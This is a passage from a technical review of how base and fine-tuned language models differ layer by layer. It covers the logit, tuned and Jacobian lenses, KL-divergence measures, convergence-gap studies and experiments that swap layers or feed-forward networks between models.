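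Slopes tended to be steeper when the new objective was further from the one used in pretraining. Billa estimated this distance before training, from how differently the two objectives would push the last layer's hidden states, and found that it correlated positively with steepness in eight of nine models. SFT keeps the pretraining loss and changes only the text, so it might produce a relatively gentle slope. The study did not test instruction tuning or RL fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether this is true or what profile training on a reward would produce.

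## Reading predictions at each layer with the logit lens and tuned lens

The logit lens and the tuned lens convert the hidden state at any layer into probabilities over the vocabulary, so researchers can compare the predictions a base model and its chat version would make if they stopped at that layer. Similarity indices and weight changes do not measure how these predictions differ. A large difference between the two models' hidden states may leave the next token unchanged, while a small one may raise an answer's probability from 70% to 95%.

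### The logit lens

Because every layer adds to the residual stream, the final logits $z$ of a model with $L$ layers depend on the hidden state after any layer $\ell$ and on the updates still to come:

$$z = W_U\,\text{norm}\Bigl(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L}\Delta_k\Bigr)$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding and norm is the final normalisation. The logit lens drops the remaining updates:

$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\bigr)$$

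The logit lens requires no training, and at the last layer it gives the model's actual output. Researchers first tried it on GPT-2 in 2020. By the middle layers, the model's final prediction often already ranked near the top of the possible next tokens, and later layers mostly refined the ranking.

The calculation is simpler for a question with two candidate answers. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, use the fact that the log-odds between two tokens are a single dot product:

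$$\ln\frac{p_\ell(\text{Canberra})}{p_\ell(\text{Sydney})} = \text{norm}(h_\ell)\cdot(u_{\text{Canberra}}-u_{\text{Sydney}})$$

Each $u$ is a token's row in the unembedding matrix. All other tokens cancel out of this value, so it would not change if a chat model had merely stopped expecting "located". Plotting it against depth shows at which layers Canberra's lead grows.

The logit lens often fails in early layers. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) give two reasons in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. First, later layers may add roughly the same vector to every hidden state, and the model can come to rely on it. The logit lens skips those layers and omits the vector, so the unembedding receives an input unlike those it normally gets. Second, hidden states change format with depth. In Pythia 12B, the pattern of variation among dimensions drifted steadily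 from layer to layer, and a few outlier dimensions appeared early on.

The resulting errors can be severe. In one example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave no sensible predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction was often the input token in more than half the layers.

The logit lens's output may be biased even where it looks sensible. Belrose and colleagues averaged its predictions over many texts and found that it systematically gave some tokens more probability, and others less, than the final layer did. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, this bias was 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared differed by only 0.0068 bits.

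Such a bias matters to anyone who treats the sequence of predictions as a belief that develops through the network. A rational agent's belief shouldn't move in a predictable direction, because the agent could have made the change already. If layer 10 always gives "the" too little probability, the later rise may reflect a fault in the lens rather than new evidence. *PatchLens* (2026) adds that later layers may overwrite the leading token, and that information the model uses later may never rank highly.

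### Training a correction for each layer

The tuned lens inserts a trained affine map, meaning a matrix multiplication followed by an added constant, before the usual final steps:

$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\bigr)$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ converts the hidden state at layer $\ell$ into the format of the final layer, and the vector $b_\ell$ replaces the constant part of the missing updates from later layers. Each layer has its own $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, while the model stays frozen.

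Belrose and colleagues initialize each matrix to the identity, so the tuned lens begins as a logit lens. They then train it to reduce the KL divergence from the model's final prediction to the lens's prediction, averaged over many tokens, using 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. Because the target is the model's own output rather than the true next token, learning facts that the model lacks would not reduce this divergence.

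*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports that the tuned lens was less biased than the logit lens and predicted text better in every model family tested. The paper also checks whether the tuned lens relies on directions that matter to the model. It identifies the directions at layer 18 of Pythia 410M that most influence the lens, then erases each one from the model's hidden states. A direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model's output had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large influence on the lens but little on the model.

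### How a tuned lens can anticipate the answer

A drawback of training on the final answer is that an affine map may learn that certain early signals usually precede a certain output, and then produce that output before the model has computed it.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found signs of this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a proprietary Anthropic model. They compared both lenses with a third method, the Jacobian lens, which replaces the trained map with a matrix of average effects:

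$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad p_\ell=\text{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\bigr)$$

The derivative describes how a small change to the hidden state at position $t$ would affect the final hidden state at the same or a later position $t'$. The average covers many positions and about a thousand texts.

On one prompt, the model had to identify Mars before it could answer "red". The Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increased. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from the early middle layers onwards, and "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks in some layers. Across six sets of prompts with a known intermediate step, the tuned lens recovered that step less often than either of the other lenses.

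In roughly the first third of the network, the tuned lens's matrix was almost the identity, and its whole advantage over the logit lens came from the constant $b_\ell$. That constant is the same for every prompt, so the closer match with the final output in these layers is not evidence of what a layer has computed for a particular prompt.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tested whether the lenses could identify the best layer of Gemma-2-2B for steering, which adds a vector to a hidden state to make a chosen answer more probable. The logit lens picked the best layer, or one nearly as good, for four of five families of questions, while the tuned lens did so for only one. On arithmetic, steering at the layer picked by the tuned lens slightly lowered the probability of the desired answer.

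These findings can be consistent with the 0.89 correlation. Erasing a direction may damage the final output because several later layers use it, even though the unembedding cannot yet decode the answer from the current layer. A tuned lens shows what an affine map can extract from a layer, which may be more than the model has determined by that layer.

At most layers, the Jacobian lens matches the model's next-token prediction less closely than even the logit lens does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, notes that the Jacobian lens identifies only concepts that fit in a single token and works best at relative depths of about 0.38 to 0.92 in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

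### KL divergence and two different distances

Comparing two sets of predictions requires a measure of how far apart they are. The KL divergence from distribution $P$ to distribution $Q$ is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It is zero when the distributions match and has no upper limit. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits.

Suppose a base model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and its chat version gives them 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. The divergence of the chat model from the base model is

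$$0.90\ln\frac{0.90}{0.60}+0.08\ln\frac{0.08}{0.30}+0.02\ln\frac{0.02}{0.10}=0.365-0.106-0.032\approx 0.23\text{ nats}$$

Swapping the two models gives 0.31 nats, because KL divergence weights each token by its probability under the first distribution. A reported KL divergence is therefore ambiguous unless the paper states the direction.

Researchers use KL divergence for two quantities that are easy to confuse. Same-layer divergence compares the fine-tuned model F with the base model B at one depth:

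$$D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p^F_\ell\,\|\,p^B_\ell\bigr)$$

The convergence gap compares a layer's prediction with the same model's final prediction, and each model has its own:

$$D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p_\ell\,\|\,p_L\bigr)$$

Same-layer divergence shows at which layers the two models' predictions differ, and the convergence gap shows how late in the network a model's predictions approach its final output. The table gives both, in nats, for two hypothetical layers of the example models.

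| Predictions at the layer | Same-layer divergence | Base model's convergence gap | Chat model's convergence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models predict 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.56 |
| Each model already has its final prediction | 0.23 | 0 | 0 |

When both models predict 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 at an earlier layer, the chat model is much further from its final prediction only because that final prediction is more confident. Overconfidence can therefore increase a chat model's convergence gap even at layers that fine-tuning did not change.

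### One shared lens or one for each model

A comparison at the same layer also depends on whose unembedding the experimenter uses. Write $x$ for a model's normalised hidden state and $v$ for the difference between its unembedding rows for "Canberra" and "Sydney". The difference in log-odds between the two models is then

$$x^F\!\cdot v^F - x^B\!\cdot v^B = (x^F-x^B)\cdot v^B + x^F\!\cdot(v^F-v^B)$$

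The first term on the right is the change in the hidden state, measured with the base model's unembedding, and the second is the change in the unembedding. Using the base model's lens for both models measures only the first term, while using each model's own lens measures the sum of both terms.

If a chat model were identical to its base model except for a doubled unembedding matrix, applying the base model's lens to both would show no divergence at any layer, including the last, even though the chat model's outputs would be far more confident. Separate lenses would show differences at every layer, as if the changes were spread through the network, although only the final matrix had changed. Separate lenses show what each model would output if it stopped at a given layer, and a shared lens isolates changes in the hidden states, so a study of confidence needs both.

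A tuned lens's maps might fit only the model they were trained on. Belrose and colleagues tested this with LLaMA 13B and Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. They combined the maps trained on LLaMA with Vicuna's unembedding and compared the result with a lens trained on Vicuna. They found no significant difference on conversations. On RedPajama, a collection of general text, the lens with LLaMA's maps was at most 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's final output than the lens trained on Vicuna.

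That worst case of 0.3 bits per byte isn't negligible, since it is roughly 0.8 nats per token at about four bytes per token. A borrowed lens that fits badly also makes the chat model appear further from its final prediction than it is. The lens trained on Vicuna had an advantage on RedPajama because that was also its training text, so the conversations may be the fairer test.

Dalton (2026) reports a less reassuring result in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, after applying a Jacobian lens fitted on the base version of Olmo 3 7B to three checkpoints of its chat version, taken after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The test used 30 places in written additions where the model was about to write a carried digit. Dalton decoded layer 23 with each checkpoint's own final normalisation and unembedding, then again with the base model's. The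 table shows the median rank of the correct digit, where 1 is best.

| Checkpoint | Its own final steps | The base model's final steps |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 1,136 | 1.5 |
| After DPO | 33,643 | 2 |
| After reinforcement learning | 49,591 | 2 |

A rank of 49,591 is no better than chance, since it is about halfway down a vocabulary of roughly 100,000 tokens. The mismatch depended heavily on position. Just before the result of each sum, the median rank was between 1 and 2 with either method.

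An effect this large is surprising because preference tuning and reinforcement learning usually change the weights so little. The sample is also small, and Dalton chose cases where the carry seemed especially important. Still, someone who used only the checkpoints' own final steps would have concluded that fine-tuning had removed the digit from layer 23, even though the base model's final steps could still recover it.

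### Instruction-tuned models settle later

*The Convergence Gap* (Zhou, May 2026) compares how base and instruction-tuned models approach their own final predictions, using one pair from each of six families: Llama 3.1, Mistral, OLMo 2, Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-V2. In each pair, the instruction-tuned model stayed further from its final prediction until later in the network.

Greater confidence in the final prediction could produce this result on its own. Zhou therefore matched tokens on three properties of each model's final prediction: the probability of the top token, its margin over the runner-up, and the entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread. Zhou found matches for at least 79.6% of the tokens. After matching, the instruction-tuned models' convergence gap in the late layers was still larger by 0.425 nats with the logit lens and 0.762 nats with the tuned lens.

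The logit-lens figure is the safer of the two. A larger gap under a tuned lens may mean only that an affine map predicts the chat model's answer less accurately. The gap is also small enough that applying the base model's lens to the chat model could produce it, at least in the worst case found for Vicuna.

Tokens matched on confidence may still differ in difficulty. Chat models tend to be overconfident, so a token that a chat model predicts with 90% confidence may be harder than one the base model predicts with the same confidence. Harder predictions may take more layers, so harder tokens could explain some of the remaining gap. Belrose and colleagues found that Pythia 12B's predictions tended to settle in later layers for the examples it took longest to learn in training, with a positive correlation on all 11 tasks they report.

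Zhou also ran two checks that do not use the final prediction. The first used Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much predictions differ between neighbouring layers. Over the remaining layers, this divergence was 0.052 higher in the instruction-tuned models. The second counted how often the leading token changed in later layers, and found 0.203 more changes in the instruction-tuned models, or about one extra change for every five tokens. Both figures measure how predictions change between layers within each model, although the paper introduces the checks as comparisons between the two models at the same layer.

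Counting how often the top token changes is the more informative check, because multiplying all the logits by the same positive number never changes which token ranks first. The count is evidence that the late layers of instruction-tuned models do more than raise the probability of a token that already ranks first. However, most tokens in ordinary text concern wording and format, so an extra change could be a switch from "The" to a bold heading and need not involve the model's assessment of any fact.

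### How much of the gap comes from the chat template

The chat template could explain some of the gap, because only the instruction-tuned models received one. The main curves also cover different amounts of text for the two types of model. In Mistral, for example, they cover 1.38 million tokens for the base model and 0.50 million for the instruction-tuned one.

In a stricter test of the template, Zhou had the instruction-tuned model write one continuation per prompt, then fed those same tokens to the base model as plain text and to the instruction-tuned model both with and without its template. The test covered four of the model families and used the logit lens. A second run used continuations written by the base model. The table shows how much larger the instruction-tuned model's late convergence gap was than the base model's, in nats.

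| Who wrote the text | Tokens compared | With chat template | Without template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned model | All | +1.181 | +0.549 |
| Instruction-tuned model | Matched on final prediction | +0.548 | +0.202 |
| Base model | All | +0.610 | +0.429 |
| Base model | Matched on final prediction | +0.025 | +0.012 |

On text from the instruction-tuned model, removing the template cut the difference by more than half. Also matching the final predictions reduced it to 0.202 nats, about a sixth of the original.

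On text from the base model, the difference nearly disappeared after matching. This result is less certain because the matching was poorer and the 95% interval for the comparison with the template ran from −0.183 to +0.233, so a gap of 0.2 nats could still exist. Zhou treats the run as evidence only for the direction of the effect, citing the unmatched figures, which remain positive.

The matched figures support a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. Instruction-tuned models clearly settle on their predictions in later layers when they process their own kind of text in their own format. It is still unclear whether they also do so on other text after controlling for their greater confidence.

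Zhou defends using the template because it is part of the model that developers release, which makes sense for studying a deployed chatbot. Leaving it out makes it easier to locate what fine-tuning changed in the weights, but gives the chat model unfamiliar input. Zhou also moved late feed-forward layers between the models and found that they affected the gap more than earlier ones did. The gap does not show where the models diverge, because they could diverge at layer 5 and still reach their separate answers at different speeds.

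### How far apart the final outputs are

Same-layer divergence is easiest to measure at the last layer, where it is the divergence between the models' actual outputs and needs no lens. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) estimates it for 66 pairs of base and fine-tuned models on 10,000 text excerpts. The table lists the median for these pairs alongside other comparisons from the same study.

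| Comparison | Median KL divergence, bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Base model and fine-tuned version | 0.40 |
| Model before and after 8-bit quantization | 0.44 |
| Model before and after 4-bit quantization | 0.49 |
| Random pair of the same model type | 0.95 |
| Random pair from all model types | 2.2 |
| Neighbouring layers of one model, logit lens | 3.0 |

Quantization stores weights at lower precision to save memory, and 8-bit versions usually behave much like the originals. By this measure, fine-tuning typically changes a model's predictions about as much as 8-bit quantization does. The comparison is rough because the two medians come from different sets of models. The excerpts were also general text with no special emphasis on conversations, where chat models should differ most from their bases.

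Kishino and colleagues approximated the divergence in these figures from how much the difference between two models' log-probabilities varies from one text to another, rather than computing it from next-token probabilities. The scale is useful for ranking comparisons, but 0.40 bits per byte shouldn't be compared directly with Zhou's nats per token.

Under the logit lens, the difference between neighbouring layers of a single model appears several times larger than the effect of fine-tuning on the output. Kishino and colleagues note that predictions decoded from shallow layers contain substantial noise, and noise that large could hide a real difference between a base model and its fine-tuned version.

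Averages over tokens also hide where predictions change, because reinforcement learning changes them strongly at only a small share of positions. Two studies from October 2026 help locate these positions. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) gave base models and their RL-trained versions the same text on mathematics problems. The divergence was largest at the start of the response and fell sharply afterwards, whichever model had written the text.

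*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) labelled the 10% of positions with the largest divergence and tried to predict them from the base model alone. The base model's uncertainty predicted them with an AUROC of up to 0.98, while position in the response did little better than chance, at 0.53 to 0.57. Position can be a weak predictor even if divergence is high at the opening, because the opening is only a few tokens out of hundreds or thousands. An average divergence of 0.02 nats over a hundred tokens could come entirely from one token with a divergence of 2 nats, perhaps the one that begins the answer. A study of confidence should therefore report the answer tokens separately.

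### Comparing the two models inside the network

There is little direct evidence on how much base and fine-tuned models' predictions diverge at the same layer before the output. No study appears to have published the KL divergence between a base model's decoded predictions and those of its chat version at every layer.

Besides testing the choice of final steps, Dalton measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between successive Olmo 3 checkpoints at layers 7, 15 and 23 of 32, using the shared Jacobian lens and the base model's final steps. The divergence was largest at layer 23, just before the model wrote a carried digit. It was much larger between the SFT and DPO checkpoints than between the DPO and reinforcement learning checkpoints.

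This pattern is consistent with a difference that grows with depth, but it cannot show a late break because the deepest layer tested is at a relative depth of 0.72, before the layers where the CKA of OLMo 2 32B drops. The comparison also starts from the SFT model, so it leaves out whatever SFT changed. The Jacobian lens may contribute to the pattern by missing differences in early layers, where Gurnee and colleagues found that it is sensitive to only a limited set of directions. But the raw hidden states also changed most at layer 23, so the lens probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

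In *Boosting Reasoning in Large Multimodal Models via Activation Replay*, Xing, Hu and colleagues (2025) used the logit lens to measure the relevant quantity, the KL divergence between base and RL-trained models at the same layer, in models that process images as well as text. But they rescaled the values within each layer before plotting them, which removes any information about how the divergence changes with depth.

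Xing and colleagues' main finding was that positions with confident decoded predictions shifted more than positions with uncertain ones. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* found the opposite pattern, but it looked at the words of the response, while Xing and colleagues looked at image tokens in the input, where the model never has to output a prediction.

Gurnee and colleagues provide the clearest example of a difference well before the output. They applied the Jacobian lens in the same way to a fine-tuned production model and its base. In one prompt, a user reported taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and added that the pain was gone. At the word "is" in the remark about pain, the lens gave "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for a middle layer of the fine-tuned model. When the dose was a standard 1,000 mg, it gave "safe" and "safely". For the base model, it gave "pain", "now" and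 "feels" at both doses.

On nine prompts that mentioned a bereavement, words such as "sorry" and "grief" ranked high in both models during the response. In the fine-tuned model, they also tended to rank high earlier, while it was processing the user's message. This shows that fine-tuning can change what the middle layers represent about a situation, and that the change can appear many tokens before the answer. Many experiments compare only the last token, so they would miss where the change began. The researchers wrote these small sets of prompts to provoke a reaction, so the results do not show how common the effect is.

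## Swapping layers between the base and fine-tuned model

Two models' hidden states can differ at layer 28 without layer 28 causing their answers to differ. The layer may only be passing on a change that began at layer 10, or the difference may lie in directions that the remaining layers do not use, so that it has no effect on the answer. Telling these cases apart takes an experiment, such as replacing part of one model with the same part of the other and checking whether the answer changes.

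An experimenter can swap hidden states to find where information takes effect, or swap weights to find which parameters produce it. The two methods can pick out different parts of the network. *Weight Patching* (2026) used each method to choose 5% of the attention heads and neurons, then copied their fine-tuned weights into the base model. Both hybrids recovered a substantial part of the fine-tuned model's ability to follow instructions, but the one whose parts were chosen by swapping weights consistently did better.

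Accuracy on MMLU, one of the measures Zhao and colleagues used for their block swaps, can miss a swap's effect on the model's confidence. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends measuring the difference between two tokens' logits, which is more sensitive and can reveal components that make the correct answer less likely.

### The four-cell test

Zhou built a test on such logit differences. The base and fine-tuned models continue the same plain-text prompt, each always choosing its most probable token, until they first disagree. At that position the fine-tuned model prefers one token, $t^F$, and the base model another, $t^B$. Zhou then cuts both networks at a relative depth of about 0.6, runs the text through the early layers of one model, and passes the hidden states at every position to the late layers of the same model or the other one. The outcome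 is the margin between the two tokens:

$$Y(\text{early},\text{late}) = \text{logit}(t^F)-\text{logit}(t^B)$$

There are four combinations:

| | Base late layers | Fine-tuned late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Base early layers | $Y(B,B)$, the base model | $Y(B,F)$, a hybrid |
| Fine-tuned early layers | $Y(F,B)$, a hybrid | $Y(F,F)$, the fine-tuned model |

All four use the fine-tuned model's final normalisation and unembedding, so changes to those parts cannot affect the comparison. Using the base model's versions instead gave nearly the same result.

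Replacing the base model's late layers with the fine-tuned ones has one effect after base state and another after fine-tuned state:

$$\Delta_B = Y(B,F)-Y(B,B), \qquad \Delta_F = Y(F,F)-Y(F,B)$$

The interaction is their difference, $C=\Delta_F-\Delta_B$. It is zero if the late layers' changes shift the margin equally whichever model supplies their input. It is positive if those changes raise the margin more when the input comes from the fine-tuned model's early layers.

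Zhou ran the test on five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. On average, the late effect was +0.759 logits when the late layers received the base model's state and +2.439 when they received the fine-tuned model's state. The interaction, which is the difference between the two, was +1.680. The fine-tuned late layers multiplied the odds of $t^F$ over $t^B$ by about 2.1 with the base state and about 11.5 with the fine-tuned state. The interaction was positive in every pair, from +1.253 in Llama-3.1-8B to +2.534 in Mistral 7B.

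A positive interaction can arise even if the fine-tuned late layers only amplify the existing margin. Suppose the base model's margin is −1, the fine-tuned early layers raise it to +1, and the fine-tuned late layers double any margin. The late effect is then −1 after the base state and +1 after the fine-tuned state, so the interaction is +2. But doubling alone would make the effect after the base state negative, and Zhou's average was positive, so the late layers must do more than amplify the margin.

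Half of the 600 prompts were conversation, a quarter were formatting instructions and a quarter were safety tests. Many first disagreements on such prompts are probably about wording or layout, so these averages are only indirect evidence about confidence in facts.

### Which token the hybrids choose

Zhou also recorded the most probable token in each cell. With base early layers, switching to the fine-tuned late layers changed the top token in 48.6% of cases, but changed it to the fine-tuned model's top token in only 22.3%. In roughly a quarter of cases, the hybrid's top token differed from those of both original models.

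With fine-tuned early layers, the same switch changed the top token in 52.9% of cases. In the other 47%, the fine-tuned early layers produced the fine-tuned model's token even with the base model's late layers. By this count, the changes in the first 60% of the network were enough to produce the fine-tuned model's token about twice as often as the changes in the last 40%.

These choices can affect whether a model reaches the right answer. On school mathematics problems, Zhou made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct continue from either its own token or the base model's at a point where the two tokens differed. It solved 74.9% of the problems when continuing from its own token and 71.7% when continuing from the base model's. For the final Tülu 3 model, the figures were 80.9% and 78.4%.

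### Seven models from one base

The interaction varies widely even among models fine-tuned from the same base. Zhou tested seven fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B on 1,400 prompts, this time including factual and reasoning questions.

| Fine-tuned model | Interaction, logits |
|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | −0.535 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | +0.458 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | +1.391 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +1.570 |
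| Hermes 3 | +1.646 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | +1.732 |
| Tülu 3, final | +2.202 |

OpenMath2, a model fine-tuned on mathematics, is the clearest contrast with the instruction-tuned models. On mathematics prompts, its late layers raised the margin by 3.430 logits when given the base model's state and by 3.275 when given its own. The difference of −0.154 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. OpenMath2's late layers therefore have a large effect that is equally strong on input from a model without the mathematics training.

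Further training does not always create an interaction. Zhou continued next-token training of the same base model on either code or biomedical text, which improved its predictions of new text in each field by nearly 5%. The interactions on the common prompts were −0.002 and +0.018, but the biomedical model's interaction rose to +0.283 on biomedical prompts.

Within the Tülu 3 series, the interaction increased most between SFT and DPO. Preference tuning may have made the late layers more dependent on the early ones, but the increase could have other causes. Each checkpoint's predictions differ from the base model's at different positions and over different tokens, and a more confident checkpoint tends to have larger margins, which can also enlarge the interaction.

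### Familiar instructions and nonce codes

The seven models differ in data, training method and amount of training, so comparing them cannot show what causes an interaction. Zhou therefore ran a controlled experiment on Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, training two versions of each base model to answer in four formats: plain text, JSON, XML and reversed spelling. Both versions had the same problems, target responses and training settings, but one received the format request in ordinary words and the other received a nonce code, an arbitrary label such as "::DAX::" that had no prior meaning for the model.

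Both versions followed the requested format at least 99.8% of the time. The interaction was larger with nonce codes, by 5.56 logits in Qwen and 4.18 in Llama. This difference was positive for all three random seeds in each model but varied considerably, from 3.05 to 9.50 logits in Qwen and from 2.09 to 6.73 in Llama.

Zhou suggests that the base model's early layers already represent a familiar request such as "answer in JSON", so the fine-tuned late layers can use their output. A nonce code means nothing to the base model until training links it to a format. If the fine-tuned early layers learn that link, the fine-tuned late layers work poorly when paired with the base model's early layers. Early and late layers can therefore contribute differently to the same response, depending on how the model learned to recognise the request.

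In two of the three Llama runs, the interaction with nonce codes was still negative, though less so than with familiar words, so the experiment does not show that new codes always make the late layers dependent on the early ones. Zhou's initial analysis compared the target token with different alternative tokens in the two conditions. Zhou then avoided that problem by measuring the target token's logit alone, which gave differences of +2.15 in Qwen and +4.13 in Llama. The lower end of the Qwen interval was just above zero, at +0.06.

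### Boundary, alignment and token choice

The result for the five pairs does not depend on cutting the networks at 0.6. The average interaction was +1.667 with the cut at 0.4 and peaked at +1.795 at 0.5. It then declined steadily to +0.843 at 0.9 and +0.340 for the last layer alone. Some decline is inevitable because later cuts leave fewer layers to swap. The dependence does not appear suddenly at any depth, as it might have if fine-tuning had added a self-contained late module.

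A general rotation of the coordinates does not explain the interaction either, since it hardly changed when Zhou first aligned the two models' hidden states. The choice of token matters more. At randomly chosen later disagreements, the interaction was 56% as large as at the first disagreement. When Zhou scored the same pair of tokens at earlier positions, where the models still agreed, only 3% of the interaction remained. The effect is therefore specific to points of disagreement, which are a minority of positions in most text, and measuring it at the first disagreement overstates its usual size.

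### Grafting late feed-forward networks

In the convergence-gap study, which found that the predictions of instruction-tuned models settle in later layers, Zhou swapped only the feed-forward networks and left attention in place. Each swap covered an early, middle or late window of about 40% of the network, and the text stayed fixed. The table shows the average change, in nats, in the convergence gap over the last fifth of the layers.

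| Feed-forward networks moved | Early window | Middle window | Late window |
|---|---|---|---|
| From fine-tuned model into base | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.34 |
| From base into fine-tuned model | −0.10 | −0.23 | −0.51 |

The late graft made the base model settle later, and the reverse swap made the fine-tuned model settle earlier. As a control, Zhou replaced the graft's effect on the hidden states with random changes of the same size. These raised the gap by only 0.003 nats, compared with 0.327 for the real graft in the same experiment. The size of the late change is therefore not enough to explain the delay in settling.

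The comparison between windows still favours the late window, because it contains the layers where Zhou measured the gap. Swaps in the early and middle windows could affect those layers only indirectly.

A follow-up with six differently placed windows weakened the evidence for one of the two swaps. Grafting the full late window into the base model raised the gap by only 0.070 nats, with an interval from −0.048 to +0.189. The reverse swap still lowered the gap, by 0.625 nats. Swapping the layers just before the late window also lowered it, by 0.384 nats, so the effect has no sharp boundary. There is good evidence that the fine-tuned model needs its late feed-forward networks to settle late, but much weaker evidence that those networks can produce the delay in a base model. This fits the four-cell result, in which late changes had less effect on base state.

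Zhou also replaced the late feed-forward networks in Gemma 3 4B, from the model family with the clearest effect, with those of the base model and let the resulting model write freely. In blind comparisons on conversational prompts, judges preferred the original chat model 94.7% of the time. Accuracy fell from 51.7% to 48.3% on 60 multiple-choice questions, a difference of two answers, and rose from 85.0% to 92.5% on 40 reasoning problems, a difference of three. The late networks clearly mattered for conversational style in this model, but the test was too small to detect a modest effect on knowledge or reasoning.

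### A late effect with an early source

Laubrock had models judge whether a German text was written by a human or an AI, and found that fine-tuning changed their judgments. In the two models with published checkpoints for each stage, the change occurred during SFT. Laubrock joined the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another, a technique called model stitching, and traced the change to weights in the early layers.

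Laubrock then swapped hidden states at selected positions in the prompt. From the middle of the network onwards, swapping states at positions after the text, such as the question, transferred the change from one checkpoint to the other, but swapping the states of the text itself did not. Plausibly, the changed early weights altered how the model processed the question, and later layers carried the result to the answer.

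The location depends on the task. In the same study, stitching pointed to the middle layers instead when the task was judging the truth of negated statements.

### Layers that change and layers that matter

A broader study from September 2026, *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, tested whether the layers that change most during fine-tuning also matter most for the task. It fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. It measured change with CKA and the KL divergence between the base and fine-tuned models' attention patterns.

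To measure importance, the study used edge attribution patching. An edge is a connection from one component, such as an attention head, to a later one. The method runs the model on an ordinary input $x$ and on a corrupted version $x'$, for example a film review with the word "tedious" masked. It then estimates how much the task score $\mathcal L$ would change if edge $u \to v$ carried its corrupted value:

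$$S_{u\to v}=\left|\,\mathbb E\left[\nabla_{a_v}\mathcal L\cdot\bigl(a_v(x)-a_v(x')\bigr)\right]\right|$$

The gradient describes how sensitive the score is to the input of component $v$, and the bracket is the change in that input. Because this is an approximation, the study also corrupted the 400 highest-scoring edges directly. Performance fell by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random edges.

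The hidden states changed most in roughly the last tenth of the network, as in other CKA studies. The important edges clustered in a few layers, which were often not the layers that had changed most. The paper concludes that the size of a change is only weakly related to its causal importance.

This is a good reason not to use a CKA curve to judge which layers matter. But the method identifies what the fine-tuned model needs for the task, not which changes improved its performance. A layer that recognises sentiment words could be essential even if it is identical in the base model. Finding the changes that improved performance would require swapping layers between the two models.

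*Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) found a similar mismatch between two measures of change. It used a method from brain research to describe a model's internal organisation with a set of coordinates, and averaged these within each layer. How far a layer's average coordinates shifted after reasoning training did not track how much its weights changed.

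Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, measured each layer's importance by setting all its attention and feed-forward weights to zero, one layer at a time, so that the residual stream passed through unchanged. They tested the base, instruction-tuned and RL-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, as well as versions trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model.

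The same layers were critical for mathematics in all four versions: layer 23 of 28 in Qwen, and layers 15 and 18 of 32 in Llama. Removing a critical layer lowered accuracy by 60% to 80%. Without layer 23, the Qwen base model still wrote fluent step-by-step solutions, but in one it calculated 120 ÷ 0.4 as 2,400 instead of 300. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, no single layer was critical, and the largest drops were between 10% and 30%.

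Nepal and colleagues conclude that pretraining fixes which layers matter for mathematics and that fine-tuning refines them. Their results support the first claim better than the second, because a layer can remain essential even if fine-tuning has changed what it computes. They also measured only accuracy, so fine-tuning could have changed confidence at any layer without affecting their results.

### Changes to the unembedding and to the layers below it

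The four-cell test deliberately excludes the unembedding, although that matrix could raise a model's confidence with no change in its hidden states. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, does separate the two sources mathematically. The logits are $z=W\phi$, where $W$ is the unembedding and $\phi$ is the final hidden state. A small training step therefore changes them by

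$$\delta z \approx (\delta W)\,\phi + W\,(\delta\phi)$$

The first term comes from updating the unembedding and the second from updating the layers below. Tomihari calls the first the "Representation component", which is confusing because that term involves no change to the hidden states.

Suppose the model has sampled token $y$ during RL and received reward $r$. The part of the step that comes from the unembedding then changes the logits at some other position in proportion to

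$$r\,(\phi\cdot\phi')\,(e_y-\pi)$$

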